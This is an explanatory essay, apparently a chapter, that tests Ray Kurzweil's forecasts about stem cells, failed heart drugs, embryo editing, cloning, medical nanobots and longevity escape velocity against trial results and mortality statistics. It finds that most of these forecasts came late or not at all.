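Kurzweil wrote that an 80-year-old man could have his heart replaced with the one he had at 25. Doctors would turn the man's skin cells directly into heart cells, correct their DNA, and restore their telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. The new cells would enter through the bloodstream and gradually replace the old ones, without surgery. People with type 1 diabetes could get new insulin-producing cells in a similar way, though he warned that their immune systems might destroy the new cells too.

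Within a year of the book's publication, Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka in Kyoto found a way to make almost any cell type from skin. They switched on four genes in mouse skin cells, which turned the cells into induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells) that behave much like the cells of an early embryo. Two groups did the same with human cells in 2007. Researchers can then turn iPS cells into heart, nerve or pancreas cells by exposing them to the chemical signals they would receive in an embryo. This takes two steps where Kurzweil had expected one, but he was right that an adult cell's identity could be changed. Resetting a cell also lengthens its telomeres.

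It doesn't repair mutations, though. In 2014 Japanese doctors gave a woman with failing eyesight a sheet of retinal cells made from her own skin. They called off a second patient's operation after finding genetic changes in his cells. Making a separate batch for each person is also slow and expensive, so most groups now use cells from donors, which usually requires drugs to suppress the patient's immune system. The table compares five of the best-known trials and single-patient treatments.

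| Condition and place | Source of the cells | How doctors delivered them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, mainly North America (2025) | Donated embryo | Infusion into a vein leading to the liver | 10 of 12 patients needed no insulin after a year |
| Type 1 diabetes, China (2024) | The patient's own fat tissue | Injection into the abdominal wall | One woman needed no insulin for a year |
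| Parkinson's disease, Kyoto (2025) | Donor iPS cells | Brain surgery | Movement improved in 4 of 6 patients when off their medication |
| Parkinson's disease, United States (2020) | The patient's own skin | Brain surgery | One man's symptoms held steady or improved over two years |
| Heart failure, Osaka | Donor iPS cells | Chest surgery | Eight patients treated, with no comparison group |

The Chinese diabetes patient's treatment comes closest to Kurzweil's description, but she was already taking immune-suppressing drugs because of an earlier liver transplant. Those drugs may also have protected the new cells from the disease that destroyed her original ones.

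In March 2026 Japan approved the Osaka heart treatment and a Parkinson's treatment based on the Kyoto trial, the first approvals anywhere for products made from iPS cells. Both approvals are conditional, so the companies must collect further evidence while they sell the treatments. With so few patients and no placebo groups, the trials couldn't show how much of the improvement came from the cells. Parkinson's symptoms often improve for a while after sham surgery.

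The heart treatment also falls far short of providing a new heart. Surgeons lay thin sheets of muscle cells on the outside of the heart, and much of the benefit may come from substances the cells release that help blood vessels grow. Kurzweil planned to send heart cells through the bloodstream, but most cells injected into a vein get stuck in the lungs. Cell replacement arrived later than he predicted and for a small number of patients, usually with someone else's cells. Rejuvenating a whole heart is not yet possible.

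### What became of the book's promising treatments

Kurzweil supported his forecast with treatments that were already in trials. Three of them now have long enough records to judge.

The most advanced was Pfizer's torcetrapib, which raises HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by blocking an enzyme that lowers it. People with high HDL have fewer heart attacks, so raising it seemed likely to prevent them. In Scientific American, Kurzweil wrote that phase 2 trials had shown the drug to be effective in halting atherosclerosis, the build-up of plaque in the arteries. Pfizer tested it in a trial of 15,067 patients, which it stopped in December 2006. HDL had risen by 72% in the patients on torcetrapib, but 93 of them had died, compared with 59 in the other group. The drug also raised blood pressure. In a separate trial that scanned patients' arteries, it didn't slow the build-up of plaque.

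ApoA-I Milano is a version of the main protein in HDL, found in a few Italian families with surprisingly healthy arteries. The book reports that five weekly infusions shrank plaque by 4.2% in a trial of 47 people. But only 11 were on placebo, too few for a reliable comparison. When another company tested a new preparation in 122 patients, plaque shrank slightly more in the placebo group, and the company dropped the drug in 2016. In a later trial, more than 18,000 people who had just had heart attacks received either the ordinary form of the protein or a placebo. The protein didn't significantly reduce heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease over the first 90 days.

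Kurzweil was a director of United Therapeutics, which was backing the third, a treatment for pulmonary hypertension (dangerously high pressure in the arteries of the lungs). Doctors would take cells from a patient's blood, add a gene that helps blood vessels grow, and return them. By Kurzweil's account, it had cured the disease in animals. Canadian researchers gave it to seven patients. Most tolerated it and could walk further for a time, but one died soon afterwards, and there was no placebo group. A larger trial followed, but no regulator has approved the treatment. In 2024, the FDA approved an important new medicine for the disease, sotatercept, an injected protein that works differently.

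Three failures don't refute a forecast about medicine as a whole. If each candidate had the 13.8% chance of approval that Kurzweil later quoted for drugs entering trials, there would be about a 64% chance of all three failing. But the failures do undermine his use of these candidates as evidence. Higher HDL, smaller plaques and healthier rats are stand-ins for longer, healthier human lives, and a drug can achieve them without helping patients.

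Cancer drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply show that a treatment can work in people but much less well than in animals. Kurzweil's book includes the claim that one such drug, endostatin, produced "complete regression of tumors", but omits that the tumours were in mice. Avastin, which Kurzweil also named, became a standard treatment. In its main trial for advanced bowel cancer, it extended typical survival from 15.6 months to 20.3.

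### Designer babies and clones

Kurzweil was more cautious about changing genes that children inherit. In a dialogue in chapter 5, he says the technology for designer babies is ten to twenty years away (2015 to 2025) and won't matter much this century because other revolutions will overtake it.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The edits didn't reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and at least one twin seemed to carry a mixture of edited and unedited cells. Doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children, so the girls had little to gain. A third edited child was born in 2019, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

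The date was therefore right for a crude version of the technology, but not for one that parents could safely use. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, announced in October 2025 that it had raised nearly $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe, and a New York company, Manhattan Genomics, is pursuing the same goal. US law bars the FDA from considering a trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Parents can already pay companies to rank their IVF embryos by genetic risk, but this only lets them choose among the genes they have passed on.

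Kurzweil was much more confident about cloning, writing that "there is no doubt that human cloning will occur, and occur soon". He thought it unethical until it was safe, but expected people to do it anyway for publicity or to gain a weak kind of immortality. More than twenty years later, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby.

In 2013 researchers in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2018 a team in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. The Shanghai team transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy babies. When they used cells from adult monkeys, two babies were born and both soon died. Kurzweil had predicted that methods which worked in advanced animals would "work quite well in humans", but the method still fails far too often in monkeys to try on people.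 iPS cells also removed the main medical reason to perfect cloning, since doctors no longer need a cloned embryo to grow tissue that matches a patient.

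## Medical nanobots and radical life extension

Kurzweil expected biotechnology to slow ageing and nanobots to stop it. In a dialogue in chapter 5, he tells a 25-year-old woman that nanobots able to repair her cells are 20 to 25 years away (2025 to 2030). He thinks her biological age will then settle somewhere in the thirties.

Kurzweil gave more specific dates in other passages. He expected "full-scale nanotechnology" in the 2020s and prototypes of robotic red blood cells one to two decades after the book, so by 2025 at the latest. Nanobots that deliver nutrients directly into the blood, so that people could eat purely for pleasure, would be "reasonably mature by the late 2020s". He predicted that by the early 2030s people would have eliminated the heart, lungs, liver, kidneys, stomach and intestines, but kept the skeleton, skin, sex organs, sense organs, mouth and brain.

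### A robotic red blood cell

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology theorist, designed the respirocyte, a robotic red blood cell. *Species Respirocytes* (Freitas, 2000) describes a hollow ball of diamond-like carbon one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. Pumps powered by blood sugar would pack oxygen into the ball at 1,000 times atmospheric pressure and release it where the body needs it. A tiny onboard computer would respond to chemical and pressure sensors. The ball would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Kurzweil says in *Questions and Answers* that someone who replaced a tenth of their red cells with respirocytes could sit at the bottom of a pool for four hours.

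Nobody knows how to make a respirocyte. It would contain 18 billion structural atoms, each in an exact place. Freitas's design therefore needs a molecular assembler, a machine that the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s. The assembler's arm would press a reactive fragment of a molecule against a chosen spot, where the fragment would bond, and then fetch the next one.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers couldn't work. He thought an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his design had no fingers and relied on bringing reactive molecules together in the right position, and that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, already assemble molecules precisely. Smalley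 accepted the point about ribosomes but said that such chemistry needs water, which would limit assemblers to materials like wood, flesh and bone.

Kurzweil sides firmly with Drexler and points out that many enzymes work in solvents other than water. He is right about that, but such an enzyme is a long way from a machine that builds in diamond. Drexler showed that Smalley hadn't proved assemblers impossible, but he didn't show how to build one, and Kurzweil admits that nobody had fully specified a design.

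That is still the case. Microscope tips can pick up single atoms and place them on a surface, but nobody has built a working robot this way. At one atom a second, a tip would take about 570 years to place the atoms in a single respirocyte. A person has roughly 25 trillion red blood cells, so replacing a tenth of them would take trillions of respirocytes. Kurzweil accepted that making that many nanobots would require machines that can copy themselves.

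### The smallest robots so far

The table compares the respirocyte with three real devices. A red blood cell is about 7.5 micrometres across.

| Device | Size | Compared with a red blood cell | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirocyte (design only) | 1 micrometre | About an eighth as wide | Nothing, since nobody has built one |
| Magnetic capsule, ETH Zurich (2025) | Up to about 2 millimetres | Over 250 times as wide | Travelled through blood vessels in pigs |
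| Programmable robot, Universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan (2025) | About 300 micrometres long | About 40 times as long | Swam and measured temperature in a laboratory liquid |
| DNA tube, Beijing and Arizona (2018) | About 90 nanometres long | About an eightieth as long | Slowed tumours in mice by clotting their blood supply |

The Zurich capsule is a ball of gel containing a drug and iron oxide particles, and it has no motor or computer. Doctors release it from a catheter, steer it with magnets outside the body and follow it by X-ray. A rapidly changing magnetic field then heats the particles until the gel dissolves.

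The Pennsylvania and Michigan robot has a computer, sensors and a way to propel itself. But it runs on light, which wouldn't reach it deep inside the body, and it is far too big for the smallest blood vessels, which are about as wide as a red blood cell. The DNA tube would fit easily. When it meets a protein found on a tumour's blood vessels, it opens and exposes a clotting enzyme. That is its only programmed response, and it drifts with the blood.

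Kurzweil based his dates partly on the shrinking of components. He expected the key parts of most electronics, and of many mechanical devices, to measure less than 100 nanometres by the 2020s. He was right about electronics, and the Pennsylvania and Michigan robot exists because chipmakers can fit a computer into so little space. But a robot also needs power, which is harder to supply to a smaller robot because a solar cell a tenth as wide collects a hundredth of the light.

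Larger devices have taken over some of the work Kurzweil had in mind for nanobots. In 2016 the FDA approved a wearable sensor and pump system that measures sugar under the skin and automatically adjusts a patient's insulin. Kurzweil also wrote that a drug-releasing implant from MicroCHIPS could be on the market by 2008 if trials went smoothly. Results from its first human trial did not appear until 2012, and the implant never went on sale.

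The date Kurzweil predicted for respirocyte prototypes has passed without one. He predicted nutrient nanobots by the end of 2029, but that prediction will almost certainly fail too, because there is no prototype to improve on. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan*, Kurzweil moved his prediction for medical nanobots to the 2030s.

### Longevity escape velocity

People could live much longer without nanobots if ordinary medicine improved fast enough. The British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey called the necessary speed longevity escape velocity in a 2004 paper. If e(x, t) is the remaining life expectancy of people aged x in year t, escape velocity requires:

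e(x+1, t+1) ≥ e(x, t)

In other words, people who live through a year can expect at least as many more years as they could at its start. They can still die, and their remaining life expectancy falls in any year when the condition doesn't hold.

At current US death rates, a person's remaining life expectancy falls by only about 0.7 years between ages 65 and 66, because they have survived a year in which some people of their age died. Medicine would have to add about 0.7 years each year, rather than a full year, to keep remaining life expectancy from falling at that age.

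In Scientific American in July 2006, Kurzweil forecast that by 2021 medicine would be "adding more than a year each year" to people's remaining life expectancy. According to the US National Center for Health Statistics, remaining life expectancy at 65 rose from 18.4 years in 2005 to 19.7 in 2024. That is a gain of about 25 days a year, less than a tenth of the rate he forecast.

COVID-19 brought life expectancy at 65 back down to 18.4 years in 2021. Kurzweil's forecast was off track even before the pandemic, which he could fairly call bad luck. Between 2005 and 2019, Americans aged 65 gained only about a month of life expectancy a year.

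### Where the 150-year lifespan came from

In his book, Kurzweil cites Freitas's estimate that eliminating half of all medically preventable conditions would raise life expectancy to over 150 years. That estimate is far too high for people who still age.

An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. Halving the death rate at every age would therefore give a 68-year-old the risk that a 60-year-old has now, and would raise US life expectancy at birth from 79 to about 87. The right-hand column below repeats this calculation for larger reductions. The calculation favors Kurzweil because it assumes that deaths from accidents and violence would also fall.

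| Reduction | Life expectancy in Kurzweil's book | Life expectancy if people still age |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 150 | About 87 |
| 90% | Over 500 | About 106 |
| 99% | Over 1,000 | About 132 |

The last figure is the least certain because so few people have lived past 110. Some researchers think death rates level off after about 105, which would make that figure much higher but barely change the first one.

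Freitas (2002) used a different formula in *Death is an Outrage*, which treats the population as having a single death rate and assumes that halving it doubles life expectancy. American men's annual chance of dying fell from about 2% in 1850 to 1% in 2000, while their life expectancy rose from 38 to almost 75 years. Under this formula, halving the rate again would raise life expectancy to 150 years. A slide by Freitas from the same year, *Nanomedical Limits to Biological Life Extension*, likewise lists a single "net remaining death rate" for each expected age at death.

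But life expectancy doubled after 1850 largely because far fewer children died. Saving a two-year-old adds decades of life, compared with the few years usually gained by saving an 85-year-old. By Freitas's own figures, the age a 70-year-old could expect to reach rose only from 80 to 83 between 1850 and 2000. Medicine can't repeat the gain from saving children in rich countries, where so few now die.

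A single death rate does make sense if people stop ageing, and Freitas says clearly that he is assuming this. His nanobots would clean and repair every cell about once a year, so the risk of death would stay the same from year to year. Even then, stopping ageing later in life would help much less. He estimates that people who stayed biologically 20 would live to 600 on average, but those who stayed 60 would reach only 113. Kurzweil repeats the 150-year figure without the condition that ageing stops. He says that curing half of disease would double human life, but most of that gain would come from stopping ageing.

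### Rejuvenated mice and the first patients

Kurzweil's best evidence that ageing can be changed came from animals. Researchers had altered hormone signals in tiny worms and made them live six times as long, which he compared to a human lifespan of 500 years. The effect shrinks in larger animals. Mice that can't respond to growth hormone, which acts through some of the same signals, live up to about 40% longer. People in Ecuador with a similar mutation rarely get diabetes or cancer, but don't live noticeably longer than their relatives.

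De Grey had a more ambitious plan, which the book describes at length. He divided ageing into seven kinds of damage, including toxic cells and waste that builds up inside cells, and proposed a repair for each. Kurzweil reports de Grey's forecast that researchers would produce "robustly rejuvenated" mice within ten years (by 2015). These mice would be functionally younger than before treatment and live longer. Human treatments would follow five to ten years later.

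De Grey's own standard required treatment to start when mice were two years old, with about a year left to live, and to extend that remaining year to three. No one had come close by 2015. The best result from a drug given late in life came in 2009, when rapamycin, an immune suppressant, extended the lives of mice that were already 20 months old. The age by which 90% of them had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males.

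Results have improved since then. In 2024 a team in Singapore and London blocked an inflammatory protein called IL-11 in mice from 75 weeks of age, roughly equivalent to age 55 in humans. The mice lived about 25% longer and had less cancer and stronger muscles. In 2025 researchers in Germany combined rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib and extended median lifespan by about 35% in female mice and 27% in males, though they began treatment when the mice were young adults. De Grey's foundation gave 1,000 middle-aged mice combinations of four treatments, hoping to add a year to their lives, but fell well short. Some of these mice might count as rejuvenated under Kurzweil's looser description, about a decade later than he predicted, but none meets de Grey's standard.

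Partial reprogramming comes closer to the book's idea of resetting old cells. Researchers briefly switch on the genes that turn skin cells into iPS cells, aiming to restore a younger pattern of gene activity without changing the cell's type. Leaving the genes on for too long can erase the cell's identity and cause tumours.

In 2016, researchers at the Salk Institute used short bursts of reprogramming on mice with a disease that causes premature ageing, and the mice lived about 30% longer. The company Rejuvenate Bio later tried three of the reprogramming genes in normal mice that were 124 weeks old. Treated mice lived another 18.5 weeks on average, compared with about 9 weeks for untreated mice. The treatment roughly doubled their remaining lives but increased their total lifespan by only about 7%.

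The first human trial is much more modest. In January 2026 the FDA allowed Life Biosciences, a Boston company, to test the same three genes in people with glaucoma or a sudden loss of blood flow to the optic nerve. Doctors inject a virus carrying the genes into one eye, and the patient takes an antibiotic that switches them on. The trial mainly tests safety. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and easy to examine, but success there would not show that the method can safely rejuvenate a whole person. Gefen (2026) notes in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* that most rejuvenation research is still at an early stage and often targets particular diseases of old age.

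### The date moves to 2032

Kurzweil has postponed his predicted date for escape velocity several times. In 2006 he expected it by 2021. In 2018 he predicted it would come between 2028 and 2030, and in 2024 he changed the range to between 2029 and 2035. He gave a date of about 2032 in a lecture at MIT in October 2025, and The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) reported the same date from an interview in June 2026.

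The predicted date has therefore slipped by 11 years in about two decades. It has still drawn closer, from 15 years away in 2006 to six years away now. If it kept slipping at the same rate, it would arrive around 2040, but that estimate is extrapolated from only two forecasts.

Kurzweil now argues that people who take care of their health already get back about four months for every year they live, and that AI will soon raise this to a full year. According to Gefen, he expects AI to search millions of possible treatments and simulate their effects. The four months are hard to reconcile with the US figures, which show a gain of less than one month a year at age 65. They are closer to an older figure from Bostrom (2005), who observed in *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension* that life expectancy in the world's longest-lived country had risen by three months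 a year for 150 years. But that is life expectancy at birth, and much of the rise came from saving children, so it is a poor measure of what someone of 65 has gained.

Even that trend has weakened. Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher in Chicago, and his colleagues studied life expectancy in the United States, Hong Kong and eight of the world's longest-lived countries from 1990 to 2019. Their paper, *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), reports that gains slowed overall and estimates that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100.

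The slowdown follows from the same arithmetic as Freitas's mistake. Once most people survive to old age, death rates have to fall a long way to add even one year to life expectancy. Because the risk of death doubles with every eight years of age, escape velocity would require the death rate at every age to fall by about 8% a year. After a decade, each rate would be less than half its starting level. The age-adjusted US death rate fell by about 0.6% a year between 2005 and 2024.

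Olshansky's study extrapolates from a period when medicine treated diseases one at a time, so it doesn't prove Kurzweil wrong. Its conclusion allows an exception if researchers find a way to slow ageing itself, which Kurzweil expects them to do. A drug that slowed ageing could break the trend, just as new machines broke the trend in the cost of sequencing.

The problem is the date, because a treatment could change death rates by 2032 only if it were in widespread use by then, and researchers would first have to show that it works in people. Even rentosertib, which treats a single disease and has already reached phase 3, is probably three or four years from approval. Kurzweil hopes to save time by simulating trials, but no simulator can yet predict how a treatment will change human ageing, and checking a simulator's predictions would mean following people for years.
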